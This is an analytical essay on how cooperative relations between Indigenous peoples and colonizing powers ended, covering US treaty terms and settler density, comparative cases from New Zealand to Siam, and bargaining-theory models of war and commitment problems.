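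The score measures language, so it is only an indirect guide to how much land a nation lost or how much money it received. Catalano (2018), in *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground*, found that treaty drafters frequently borrowed content and wording from earlier documents. Harsh clauses could therefore have spread partly because officials copied them, and the 600 documents provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. But copying does not explain why more nations accepted those clauses. A bigger concern is that the United States negotiated with different nations in different decades, so the average treaty could have become harsher even if no particular nation's terms did.

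Spirling concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, the details of institutions make little difference to the weaker side. His evidence supports this for 1871, but the 1820s are less clear. In 1823, in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the Supreme Court held that Native nations could occupy their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased. Carlos, Feir and Redish argue that this ruling and two more in 1831 and 1832 changed the two sides' relative bargaining power. The law may therefore have contributed to the harsher terms, although the judges might have ruled differently if Native nations had still been as dangerous to the United States as in 1790.

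### The end of treaty-making in 1871

The change that Spirling tested began as a dispute between the two houses of Congress. The Senate ratified treaties, and the House of Representatives then had to approve funding for them. Members of the House also resented losing control over what they thought should become public land. In 1870 they tried to end treaty-making and failed. The next year Congress added a line to a spending bill saying that the United States would no longer recognize any Native nation as an independent power with which it could make treaties. According to *American Indian*, Congress took no recorded vote on the measure and consulted no Native leader.

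Ely Parker, a Tonawanda Seneca who headed the Office of Indian Affairs, had urged Congress to stop making treaties. He thought a treaty required two sovereign powers, each strong enough to make the other comply, and that Native nations no longer had that strength. Aaron Sargent, a congressman from California, said that treaties might have made sense eighty or a hundred years earlier, when great confederacies lived on the country's borders, but now "the whole thing is changed." Both men wanted the law to reflect a loss of power that had already happened, which is probably why Spirling found no break in the terms.

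Congress promised to honour the treaties it had already ratified, and officials went on negotiating agreements that both houses then approved. Some legal historians therefore treat the reform as minor, but *American Indian* presents it as part of a wider attack on tribal government, which led to the division of shared land into private plots and to a 1903 Supreme Court decision that allowed Congress to break existing treaties. A score for the wording of new agreements would not capture these serious consequences. Even so, power had shifted about fifty years before the law changed.

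### Settlers in the next county

Carlos, Feir and Redish offer more direct evidence of why the balance changed. They use records of land transfers to find the first year in which a Native nation ceded any land in each county, using 2010 county boundaries. They then compare that year with census figures for the number of settlers per square mile in the county and its neighbours at the start of each decade.

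Their method is a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. A hazard is the chance that an event will happen in a given period if it has not happened already. Here the event is the first cession of land in a county:

hazard of a cession = baseline hazard × e^(xβ)

In this equation, x stands for the characteristics of a county, and β measures how strongly each one raises or lowers the hazard. Carlos, Feir and Redish include the county's area, its settler density, and the settler density of its most densely settled neighbour. Suppose, as an invented example, that one more settler per square mile in that neighbour multiplies the hazard by 1.2. A 10 per cent chance of a cession in a decade would then rise to about 12 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance to about 24 per cent.

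They find that even a low density of settlers in a neighbouring county made a cession more likely, after controlling for the settlers in the county itself. Their averages show that the land was thinly settled when most of the first cessions took place.

| Decade | Counties with a first cession by the end of the decade | Settlers per square mile in the county | Highest density in a neighbouring county |
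|---|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 3% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 1800s | 10% | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 1810s | 34% | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| 1820s | 50% | 2.17 | 3.60 |
| 1830s | 65% | 3.86 | 6.21 |
| 1840s | 74% | 6.77 | 10.33 |
| 1850s | 76% | 10.22 | 16.03 |
| 1860s | 92% | 15.73 | 24.98 |

The densities in the table are for the start of each decade. Almost two-thirds of the counties had their first cession before 1840, when treaties still outnumbered battles in Anderson and McChesney's count. The total settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, doubling roughly every 25 years, which is close to Benjamin Franklin's estimate.

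The table covers only counties that had a first cession by 1871, so the percentage of counties with a cession was bound to reach 100 in that year. A single treaty could transfer land in dozens of modern counties, so the 1,855 counties in the data were not ceded through 1,855 separate decisions. A first cession might also cover a small corner of a county or all of it.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Settlers may have gathered near Native land because they expected the government to acquire it soon, so some of the link between settlers and cessions may come from settlers anticipating a cession rather than causing one. Squatting was illegal, and from 1807 the army could remove squatters, but it rarely did. In 1830 Congress instead began giving squatters the first right to buy the land they occupied, and it made this right permanent in 1841, so people who moved early could expect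 a reward.

A loss of bargaining power is a more plausible explanation for the more frequent land sales than better offers from buyers. Land becomes more valuable when settlers arrive next door, so a nation that could refuse to sell might still have sold more often because it could get a better price. Carlos, Feir and Redish acknowledge this possibility and answer it with Spirling's results. Better offers should have led to better terms, but the terms got worse. The settler densities suggest a reason for these harsher terms.

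### Treaties that did not last

The United States often returned for more land after a first cession. Carlos, Feir and Redish count up to five separate transfers for some counties by 1900, through treaties, statutes or presidential orders. Historians attribute much of this renegotiation to the United States breaking earlier terms, usually to shrink Native territory. For instance, the government reduced the Great Sioux reservation after the discovery of minerals in the Dakotas.

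In California, the United States did not ratify even its first treaties with Native nations. In 1851, soon after the United States had taken California from Mexico, more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties with federal officials. They agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million, roughly a ninth of the total, along with rights to various resources. California's senators opposed the treaties, and because the state held the balance of power in the Senate, that body rejected the treaties and then hid them. The nations lost their land and received no compensation.

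Senator John Weller of California defended the rejection by arguing that the government could never have protected the reservations. Some of them contained minerals, he said, and once it became profitable to dig there, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders." The argument suited Weller, whose voters wanted to mine the land, but it had a precedent in Britain's failure to keep settlers east of the Appalachians after 1763. Bargaining theorists call it a commitment problem when a side that is gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep the current terms. In California, the government was unable or unwilling to promise that its own citizens would respect a border.

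The California treaties look like evidence of negotiation if one includes unratified documents, as Spirling does, but a count of ratified treaties leaves them out. A list of army battles would also miss violence against Native Californians such as scalping, for which the state was paying bounties in 1859.

### Did harsher terms come before the fighting?

Treaty terms hardened in the 1820s by Spirling's measure, and battles began to outnumber treaties in the 1840s by Anderson and McChesney's count. If both dates are right, someone reading the treaties would have seen the shift in power about two decades before someone watching for war. The raid-or-trade model gives a reason to expect this order. The stronger side can demand a lower price as soon as the weaker side knows of its advantage, and it has no need to fight until bargaining breaks down.

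The length of the gap is uncertain. Truth on the Market dates the turn to war to about 1830, which shrinks the gap to roughly a decade. The two dates also mark different kinds of change. Spirling looks for the period when average wording shifted, while the date for violence is when battles began to outnumber treaties. Battles could have been increasing for years before then, and a fuller list of skirmishes would move that date earlier.

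The nations that received harsher terms in the 1820s were often not the ones that fought the later wars. Carlos, Feir and Redish map the battles moving west with the frontier, and they place the long wars after the Civil War on the Great Plains and near the Mexican border. Harsh treaties in the East may have warned the Lakotas what the United States would do as it grew stronger, but they do not show that the Lakotas' own terms worsened two decades before they went to war. To test whether worsening terms preceded war, a researcher would need to follow each nation separately, comparing the terms of its successive treaties with the dates of its wars.

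Some treaties followed wars. The nations that signed the Treaty of Greenville in 1795 gave up most of Ohio after losing a battle. An observer in 1830 would also have lacked Spirling's full set of documents, which he scored with knowledge of treaties from the following eighty years. But people could notice without computer analysis that the government was asking for more land, and Native negotiators certainly knew what they had signed before.

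A stronger objection is that a treaty signed under threat is not cooperation. Carlos, Feir and Redish place treaties on a range from free negotiation to signature under duress. The Treaty of New Echota is an example from the coercive end. A group of Cherokees signed it in 1835 and agreed to leave Georgia. The Cherokee Nation argued that the treaty was invalid, and Carlos, Feir and Redish agree that it was, under both Cherokee and American law. The army forced the Cherokees west anyway. In a count of treaties and battles, the Treaty of New Echota adds one treaty and no battle, the same as a fair purchase would.

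If many treaties of the 1820s and 1830s were of this kind, then Anderson and McChesney's long peaceful phase includes years in which the United States was already dominating some of its neighbours. Harsher wording would still have been an early sign of war, but a much later sign of domination, because a nation that has to sign away land on harsh terms may have lost the power to refuse some time before. The number of settlers in the next county was probably a better early warning of that loss. It could rise while relations were still friendly, and Carlos, Feir and Redish found that even small numbers mattered.

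The outcome of a refusal shows whether a nation still had a choice. In 1838 the government encouraged Native communities in Michigan to move west, but most refused, and only 651 of around 8,000 people went. The Cherokees refused in the same decade and had to leave. Both faced the same federal removal policy, but the Cherokees lived on productive farmland that settlers badly wanted, and prospectors had recently found gold there.

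## How long accommodation lasted in other regions, and what ended it

The Cherokees and the Native communities of Michigan both faced a growing settler population and had no rival empire to turn to, so comparing them can't show how much each factor mattered. These factors varied more between continents.

The table dates sustained contact from the first lasting trade, settlement or regular dealings, and domination from when one side could impose its terms on land, law and movement. An asterisk marks a date that historians dispute or that differs within the region. The Great Lakes dates come from White.

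| Region | Sustained contact | Domination | Years between | What the newcomers wanted, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes | 1650 | 1815 | 165 | Furs and warriors, then farmland |
| New Zealand | 1814 | 1840–1864* | 26–50 | Food, flax and timber, then farmland |
| Mughal India (East India Company) | 1613 | 1757–1765* | 144–152 | Cloth, then taxes |
| Gold Coast | 1482 | 1844–1874* | 362–392 | Gold and slaves, then control of the coast |
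| Hudson's Bay Company territory | 1670 | 1870–1885* | 200–215 | Furs, then farmland |
| Comanche country | 1706 | 1875 | 169 | Peace and trade, then grazing land |
| Lakota country | 1680s or 1804* | 1877 | about 190 or 73 | Furs and buffalo robes, then land and gold |
| Mexico | 1519 | 1521* | 2 | Gold and tribute |
| Peru | 1532 | 1533–1572* | 1–40 | Gold and tribute |
| Japan | 1543 | Never, but unequal treaties from 1858 | – | Silver and copper, then open ports |
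| Siam | 1511 | Never, but unequal treaties from 1855 | – | Deerskins and tin, then rice and teak |

Although the accommodations varied enormously in length, six of the first seven in the table ended between 1815 and 1885. The Gold Coast's lasted at least seven times as long as New Zealand's, mainly because the Portuguese reached West Africa more than three centuries before missionaries settled in New Zealand. A long accommodation is therefore better evidence that contact began early than that the relationship was stable.

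### New Zealand before the wars of the 1860s

In 1642, members of the Ngāti Tūmatakōkiri tribe killed four of the explorer Abel Tasman's crew, and the Dutch sailed away without landing. Europeans apparently did not return until James Cook arrived in 1769. Vincent O'Malley's *The Meeting Place* (2012) dates the middle ground from 1814, when missionaries settled in the Bay of Islands under the protection of local chiefs. Māori wanted muskets, iron tools and overseas customers. Pākehā, as Māori called Europeans, wanted food, timber, flax and sexual partners, and were too few to take them by force. According to a notice of the book in Mixed Race Studies, the two peoples had to work out whether Māori would keep the Sabbath and whether Pākehā should fear *tapu*, the Māori rules about what was sacred or forbidden. The trade was deadly for other Māori, because the first tribes to get muskets used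 them on their neighbours.

Accounts of O'Malley's book differ over when the middle ground ended. His publisher says it ended around 1840, when Pākehā became strong enough to largely dictate terms. But O'Malley's own chapter on the ending covers about 1840 to 1860, and HistoryWorks' *Meeting Place* says the forces behind the middle ground gradually weakened over those two decades. Ritchie's review of *The Meeting Place* ends the period with the Treaty of Waitangi and the start of mass migration. The treaty took effect in 1840, but migration took years to change the relative size of the Māori and Pākehā populations.

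In most of New Zealand, accommodation seems to have lasted beyond 1840, when the Treaty of Waitangi was signed. About 2,000 Pākehā (European settlers) then lived among perhaps 80,000 Māori. In the English text of the treaty, the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which most of them signed, they granted the British a right of governorship and kept their own chieftainship. The British could not yet enforce the English version. Hōne Heke, one of the first chiefs to sign, repeatedly cut down the British flagstaff at Kororāreka and went to war in 1845, and the governor later pardoned him.

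By 1858 Pākehā slightly outnumbered Māori. In 1863 the colonial government invaded the Waikato, the heartland of a movement that had chosen a Māori king and opposed further land sales. It then confiscated more than a million acres there. The invasion and confiscation meet the test for domination, though the king's followers retreated south and kept the government out of their new territory until the 1880s. Since the 1970s, Māori have also used the treaty to win compensation for confiscated land.

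In *Fatal Assumptions* (2012), Peter Entwisle shares Deloria's worry about loose uses of "middle ground", particularly for situations where one society overwhelms the other. New Zealand in the 1850s shows how hard it can be to avoid that mistake. Māori and settlers were still trading and negotiating, and Auckland relied on Māori farmers for much of its food, so an observer there could easily have missed how fast the balance between them was changing.

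### Traders in India and on the Gold Coast

In 1979 the historians Blair Kling and Michael Pearson called their collection of essays on Europeans in Asia *The Age of Partnership*. The title suits the early East India Company fairly well. The English traded at Surat, in western India, from 1613 with the Mughal emperor's permission. They bought cotton cloth, mostly with silver, since Indians wanted few English goods. Indian merchants found weavers, Indian bankers lent money, and Mughal officials collected customs duties.

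The partnership was unequal at first because the Mughals were much stronger. In 1686 the Company went to war for better terms and lost. It had to pay a fine and beg the emperor's pardon before it could trade normally again. The balance of power shifted after 1707, when the empire began to break up into provinces whose governors ruled almost independently. The Company could now take sides in local disputes, and after 1744 it also raised armies to fight the French.

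In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, captured Calcutta in a quarrel over the Company's fortifications and trading privileges. The next year Robert Clive defeated him at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian. Clive had already arranged, with the support of Bengal's leading bankers, for one of Siraj's commanders to replace Siraj as ruler. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which let it buy Bengal's cloth with the revenue. Either 1757 or 1765 is a reasonable date for the start of domination in Bengal, but the Company did not defeat the Marathas of western and central India until 1818. Indian princes went on ruling about two-fifths of the country, under British supervision, until 1947.

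On the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, the Portuguese got a local ruler's permission before building the fort of Elmina in 1482. Dutch, English and Danish traders followed. The Europeans pointed most of their cannon out to sea, to defend against one another, and paid African rulers for the land under their forts. They relied on their African neighbours for food and for trade, first in gold and later in captives. Each side needed the other to keep the trade going. But the captives, whom the traders shipped to the Americas, had no part in this accommodation.

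In 1844 chiefs of the Fante people on the coast agreed to let British officials try murders and robberies, and thirty years later Britain declared a colony. The 1844 agreement changed who controlled the law, although the chiefs had reason to want British help against the inland kingdom of Asante. Asante remained independent until 1896. Under colonial rule many chiefs kept their courts and some of their authority, and in 1935 the British allowed the Asante to restore their king.

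### The northern fur country

The Hudson's Bay Company's accommodation with its fur suppliers ended when Canada wanted the land. In 1869 the Company agreed to sell Canada its claims to the land for £300,000, and neither party consulted the inhabitants. The Métis of the Red River, descended from Native women and European traders, took up arms and obtained their own province, Manitoba, in 1870. In 1875 Plains Cree stopped a telegraph crew to press Canada for a treaty, which they got the next year.

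They still had some leverage then, but lost most of it within a few years as the buffalo disappeared. Canada withheld food from hungry bands to make them settle on reserves, and after an uprising in 1885 it required people to carry a pass when they left the reserves. Farther north, where few settlers wanted to farm, Cree families kept hunting and trapping for the Company, and some did not sign a treaty until 1905. How accommodation ended therefore depended more on whether the land could be farmed than on when the Company had arrived.

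### The Comanches and the Lakotas

Spanish records from New Mexico first mention the Comanches in 1706. By the later eighteenth century they were the strongest power on the southern plains, and Hämäläinen's *The Comanche Empire* (2008) describes the Spanish as often accommodating them. A peace in 1786 gave the Comanches gifts and access to New Mexico's markets, and the Spanish relief from raids. Smallpox had already killed many Comanches, and drought and heavy hunting later shrank the buffalo herds. The last bands surrendered to the United States in 1875, after the army destroyed their winter camp and killed their horses.

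La Vie des idées (2020) calls Hämäläinen's later book, *Lakota America*, a necessary sequel. Another review essay, *L'histoire amérindienne, ou la fin de l'anthropologie* (2024), objects that words such as "empire" sometimes distort Native history by erasing cultural differences. The Lakota case partly supports this objection. White's *The Winning of the West* (1978) describes their rise as a conquest but stresses that the western Sioux, of whom the Lakotas were the largest division, had no central government or common plan. In 1803 the Omahas and Poncas made peace with one Sioux leader while his rival was raiding them. The Poncas retaliated against the wrong village, and the peace collapsed.

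The western Sioux got guns from the French and moved onto the prairies in search of beaver and buffalo. European diseases then hurt the Sioux, who lived in small, moving bands, less than their rivals on the Missouri River, who lived in crowded farming villages. According to a trader whom White quotes, one of these rivals, the Arikaras, had fallen from 4,000 warriors to 500 by 1795.

The American explorers Lewis and Clark came up the Missouri in 1804 wanting to make the Sioux depend on American goods. They failed because the Sioux could still get European goods at trade fairs farther east. In 1809 Pierre Chouteau, leading an American force against the Arikaras, tried to recruit 300 Native auxiliaries among the Lakotas. The Lakotas warned him that his party might be destroyed and advised him to give the Arikaras presents, which he eventually did.

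Yet for more than three decades afterwards, the Sioux and the Americans found each other useful. In 1823 some 1,500 Sioux warriors joined American troops in an attack on an Arikara village, and came away with a low opinion of white soldiers. Joshua Pilcher, the government's agent on the upper Missouri, wrote in 1838 that no Indians had ever shown "a greater degree of friendship for the whites". He was probably right about how they behaved. White argues they were friendly because the two powers' ambitions had mostly complemented each other. The Sioux were taking hunting grounds from the Crows and Pawnees, while the Americans wanted trade and safe passage.

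These interests began to conflict in the 1840s, when migrants to Oregon, California and Utah drove game from the Platte Valley and brought cholera. In 1851 American officials met about 10,000 Native people at Fort Laramie to draw boundaries between their nations. The Sioux and their allies dominated the meeting. When the officials tried to keep the Sioux north of the Platte, an Oglala Lakota named Black Hawk replied that his people had taken the land to the south by conquest, which was "what the white men do when they want the lands of the Indians". The Americans gave way and granted the Sioux hunting rights there.

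White calls this treaty the height of Sioux political power. Within four years the Lakotas and the United States were at war. The Crows, Pawnees and Arikaras sided with the Americans because they had more to fear from the Lakotas. In 1876 the Lakotas and their allies destroyed much of George Custer's regiment at the Little Bighorn, but the army pursued them through the winter and the buffalo were running out. The next year Congress took the Black Hills, where prospectors had found gold, although far fewer Lakota men had agreed than an earlier treaty required. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the taking, but the Lakotas have refused the money because they want the land back.

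### Quick conquest, and contact without conquest

Mexico and Peru had no long period of accommodation. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 and took Cuzco the next year. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* puts Pizarro's army at 170 men and attributes the Spanish victories to local allies and European diseases, since the invaders had few guns.

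These conquests do include some accommodation. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, supplied Cortés with thousands of warriors and got lasting privileges in return, so not everyone in Mexico lost in 1521. The conquests also seem fast partly because of how they are dated. An Inca state survived in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. But the Aztecs and Incas had large populations that already paid tribute or owed labour to a ruler. A small force that took the ruler's place could live off that tribute and labour at once, without first learning to trade with every village. In this respect Bengal in 1757 looks more like Mexico than like the Great Lakes.

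Japan and Siam, now Thailand, had long contact with Europeans that never led to colonial rule. The Portuguese reached Japan in 1543. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, expelled them in 1639 and soon confined the Dutch to Dejima, a small artificial island at Nagasaki. The Dutch accepted this because the trade was profitable. The head of their post regularly travelled to Edo to bring the shogun gifts. Siam was generally more open, but in 1688 it expelled a French garrison that its previous king had let in.

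Japan and Siam both lost some sovereignty. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan signed treaties that fixed its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. It ended this exemption in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Siam accepted similar terms from 1855 and ceded territory to France and Britain, but kept its core territory. China also confined European traders to one port and then lost a war with Britain in 1842, so restricting foreigners cannot fully explain Japan's survival. Japan and Siam each had a central government that could collect taxes and reform its army and laws once it recognised the threat, which no village confederacy or loose alliance of bands could easily have done.

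### Settlers and disease

Where Europeans could farm, settler numbers best explain when accommodation ended. In New Zealand, Pākehā began to outnumber Māori only five years before the invasion of the Waikato. On the Canadian prairies and around the Great Lakes, accommodation also ended when a government was preparing to bring in farmers or was already failing to keep them out.

But the arrival of settlers explains very little about India or the Gold Coast, where Europeans remained a tiny minority. The East India Company took over Bengal with a few thousand soldiers, and the British rarely settled there permanently. Settlers can therefore lead to domination, but they evidently aren't necessary for it.

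Disease weakened some Indigenous peoples, but it also held back Europeans. Smallpox weakened the Aztecs during Cortés's siege and killed large numbers of Comanches. In West Africa, malaria and yellow fever probably prolonged accommodation by killing so many Europeans. The western Sioux lost power even though their population grew from 5,000 in 1804, a very low estimate, to about 25,000 in the 1850s. According to White, they were apparently the only people on the Great Plains whose numbers increased during the nineteenth century. Their numbers helped them defeat the Crows and Pawnees but were too small to hold off the United States, which had more than 23 million people.

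### The end of rivalry between empires

Adelman and Aron made a strong case that rivalry between empires protected Native peoples in North America. The Great Lakes and the Choctaws fit their argument closely, but the Lakotas fit it less well. By White's account, Lakota power reached its height in 1851, decades after the last European rival gave up its claims on the Missouri. The rivalry did matter in 1804, when goods from British Canada made American threats ineffective. After that, distance protected the Lakotas more than diplomacy did, and the worst conflict came only when many Americans wanted to cross or use their country.

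Rivalry between colonizing powers sometimes led to domination. The British East India Company built up its Indian armies while fighting the French, and it conquered Bengal during the Seven Years' War. In 1840, fear of French plans helped persuade the British to annex New Zealand. Canadian politicians wanted the Hudson's Bay Company's land partly because they thought the United States might take it first.

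These cases suggest a narrower version of the argument, in which rival empires have to bid for a people they each want as allies or trading partners, but may hurry to seize territory they both want. Siam was lucky that Britain and France each preferred to keep the other at a distance, and in 1896 they agreed to leave its central river basin alone. The Gold Coast is harder to classify. Britain declared its colony two years after the Dutch sold their forts and left, as Adelman and Aron's argument would predict, but it was also fighting Asante at the time, and it occupied the Asante capital in 1896 partly to forestall the French and Germans.

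### Guns, ships and medicine

Many historians have explained European expansion by a "military revolution". According to Times Higher Education's review, *Empires of the Weak*, the theory holds that guns and new kinds of fortresses forced European rulers to field larger and better-trained armies between 1450 and 1750. Rulers needed bureaucracies and higher taxes to pay for these armies, which led to the modern state. In this account, Europeans then used these advantages to conquer other continents.

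In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century, and that they expanded by deferring to strong states in Asia and Africa and by benefiting from disease in the Americas. They controlled the seas, but largely because the powers they dealt with cared more about land. J. Laurence Hare's review of the book quotes Sharman's claim that expansion was "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution* (2018), Sharman argues that the features that defined the military revolution in Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas, which relied heavily on local allies.

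The early entries in the table support his picture of deference. The English begged the Mughal emperor's pardon, Europeans paid rent for their forts on the Gold Coast, and the Dutch kept to their island at Nagasaki. He is less persuasive about the late eighteenth century. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any Indian ruler, and the navy to move its troops and supplies. Even against an army with the same muskets, it had an important advantage because it could keep paying its soldiers after its opponent had run out of money.

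Sharman's argument is also limited to the period before 1800, while most of the endings in the table came later. European weakness helps explain why Europeans accommodated other peoples for so long, but it cannot by itself explain why accommodation ended in the 1860s and 1870s. The Gold Coast is the case that best supports technology as the explanation. In 1824 an Asante army defeated the British and killed their governor. Fifty years later a British force with breech-loading rifles marched to the Asante capital, Kumasi, and burned it. The soldiers took quinine against malaria, and their commander got them out before the rainy season.

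Better weapons mattered less in New Zealand and on the Great Plains. In 1864, at Gate Pā, a few hundred Māori sheltered in earthworks from a heavy bombardment and then drove back an assault by a much larger British force. Many of the warriors who beat Custer had repeating rifles, while his men had single-shot carbines. The British and the Americans won these wars because they could replace their losses and keep armies in the field, while the Māori and Plains warriors also had to feed their families.

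Medicine could also help the side that later lost. In 1832 American doctors vaccinated more than a thousand Sioux, mostly Yanktonais (eastern relatives of the Lakotas), against smallpox. There was not enough money to vaccinate the Mandans and Hidatsas farther up the Missouri. When smallpox arrived in 1837, it almost destroyed the Mandans, and the Yanktonais went on attacking the survivors. The vaccinations made the Sioux stronger for a time, though the officials who paid for them probably did not intend this.

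### When the newcomers wanted something else

If the weaker side loses its protection when nobody wants its goods, falling demand should come before domination. This happened to the Choctaws, and to some extent in New Zealand, where a collapse in food prices in 1856 hurt Māori farmers who had been selling to Auckland and Australia. But demand for the Lakotas' buffalo robes was rising. Traders shipped an average of about 2,600 robes a year down the Missouri between 1815 and 1830, and by 1848 they were shipping 110,000. Buffalo became scarce long before demand for the robes fell. White blames white hunters and traders for most of the slaughter, though Native hunters also killed more animals to sell the robes.

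On the Gold Coast, falling demand at first made Europeans less interested in staying. After Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, the forts lost much of their purpose, and in 1828 the British government handed them over to a committee of merchants. The government didn't declare a colony there for nearly another half century. In Bengal, the East India Company wanted cloth as much as ever after 1757, but it could now pay for the cloth out of local taxes, so it no longer needed the consent of the people who had previously set the terms.

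As an explanation for why accommodation ended, a change in what the newcomers wanted fits more of the cases than a fall in demand does. Around the Great Lakes, fur buyers needed the villagers to stay, while farmers needed them to leave. A government that wants taxes needs people to stay and to obey. This explanation doesn't cover why the newcomers' wants changed. Wanting land was also not enough to get it, since settlers wanted the Ohio country for decades before the United States could take it securely. But a change in wants could be visible well before a government had the force to act on it.

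### How historians chose the cases

A search for long periods of accommodation before colonial domination will find only periods that ended in domination, because it excludes all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contact began cooperatively in forty regions. The newcomers eventually ruled in twenty, relations broke down within a few years in ten, and the newcomers never ruled in the other ten. A historian of colonialism would naturally write about the first twenty. A reader who knew only that work would put the chance of domination at 100 per cent, when it was 50 per cent.

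Leaving out the ten early breakdowns also makes accommodation look more durable than it was. Tasman's visit to New Zealand is in the history books because other Europeans came back. Failed trading voyages to places that were not later colonized usually get much less attention. Cases still in progress are also hard to use because their outcomes aren't known yet.

Historians have noticed a version of this problem in their own writing. In *On Borderlands*, Hämäläinen and Truett (2011) compare Adelman and Aron's account to that of Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 described American history as the settlement of a frontier that had closed. Both accounts move towards a known end, the modern nation-state. Hämäläinen and Truett worry that historians who start from that end will overlook turning points in places where empires and nations failed to get their way. They do not deny that nations won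 in the end, but they object that telling the story backwards can easily make that outcome look inevitable.

The eleven cases in the table are also not fully independent. Most of the endings fall close together in time, and in each of the first seven rows the power that took over was Britain, the United States or Canada. Industry, railways, steamships and mass emigration from Europe affected almost all of the regions at once. Counting each region as a separate test of what ends accommodation would therefore overstate the evidence.

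Mears describes a case in which neither side was European, the frontier between China and the herding peoples of the Inner Asian steppe. Confederacies of nomads raided China to obtain subsidies, trade and marriage alliances. They rarely wanted to conquer it, because only a stable Chinese government could pay them. Chinese officials often paid, since this prevented worse attacks. The arrangement broke down and formed again over some two thousand years, usually as dynasties and confederacies rose and fell together. The Mongols did conquer China in the thirteenth century, but their dynasty fell within about a hundred years and the older pattern returned. It ended for good only in the eighteenth century, when the expanding Chinese and Russian empires closed in on the steppe from both sides and left the herders nowhere to regroup.

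## Bargaining models and the predictive value of a peaceful period

In the eighteenth century, the herders of the Inner Asian steppe probably wanted much the same things from China as herders there had wanted for two thousand years. They got less because two empires had hemmed them in and they could no longer force China to pay. An observer who had studied only what each side wanted would have had little reason to expect this. Bargaining theory, which economists and political scientists use to study how parties divide something they both value, helps explain how cooperation can end even when nobody's aims have changed. It also helps with the harder question of how much an observer can learn from a long peace about what will follow.

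### What each side would get without a deal

In bargaining theory, a side's disagreement point is what it would get if bargaining failed, so it has no reason to accept less. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties will choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement points. If a unit of land is worth the same to both, each gets its disagreement point plus half of what is left.

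Suppose, with invented numbers, that villagers and newcomers share a country whose land is worth 100 a period, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. The newcomers would win with probability p, and a war would cost them c a period. Peace brings them trade worth T, which a war would end. On average, fighting is worth 100p − c to the newcomers. If they keep the peace and leave the villagers land worth s, they get 100 − s + T. They prefer peace as long as:

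s ≤ 100(1 − p) + c + T

The limit can't go above 100, because there is no more land to leave. The table also assumes that the villagers would lose 20 a period from a war.

| | Before the shift in power | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' chance of winning (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost of war to the newcomers (c) | 20 | 5 |
| Newcomers' gain from trade (T) | 30 | 0 |
| Most land the newcomers would leave | 100 | 15 |
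| What fighting is worth to the villagers | 30 | −10 |
| Villagers' land under Nash's equal split | 65 | 2.5 |

Before the shift, the newcomers would let the villagers keep everything rather than fight, but afterwards they would fight rather than leave them more than 15. They value land the same throughout, so they have not become greedier or more hostile. The trade might have ended because the beaver ran out or hats went out of fashion.

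The better chance of winning accounts for 40 of the fall from 100 to 15, the lost trade for 30 and the cheaper war for 15. These quantities correspond roughly to White's conditions for a middle ground. The chance and cost of winning determine whether one side can compel the other, and the trade measures how much it needs the other. In the example, the villagers lose three-quarters as much from no longer being needed as from the change in the military odds.

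The raid-or-trade model of American treaties makes a similar comparison for a single tract of land. Both models treat each side as one decision-maker that knows the odds, which is a poor description of the Ottawas or the Lakotas. Also, 15 is only the most the villagers can get, and how much they actually get depends on how well they bargain.

A side's disagreement point can be much worse than its life before the other side arrived. The villagers once had all the land, but after the shift they would accept 2.5 because a war would be worse. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) makes this distinction in a model of AI, but it applies to any two parties when one can harm the other. An agreement can be peaceful, and voluntary in the narrow sense that both sides prefer it to fighting, even if the weaker side wishes the two had never met. A long list of signed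 agreements is therefore poor evidence that both sides gained from contact.

### Why a rising side cannot bind itself

If war takes lives and resources, some division of the land should always be better for both sides than fighting. In the example, any share for the villagers between 30 and 100 would do before the shift. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders still fail to agree on such a division.

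One reason bargaining can fail is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and can gain by exaggerating or hiding them. In 1904 Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have spoiled the plan.

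Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem: the rising side cannot bind itself to today's terms. This can cause a war even if neither side is hiding anything. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, the declining side would like to accept a promise of restraint, but both sides know the promise would be worthless once the rising side is dominant. No court or police force can hold the stronger party to its word. In 1914 German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Fearon argues that a Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not think this fear caused the First World War on its own, but it probably made German leaders more willing to risk war.

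People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate without a court, because a cheat loses future business. This could explain long periods of accommodation, but future trade restrains a partner only while the partner wants it and the other side can still withhold it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of many more years as neighbours doesn't deter either from shooting, because the victim couldn't retaliate.

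### When the declining side would rather fight early

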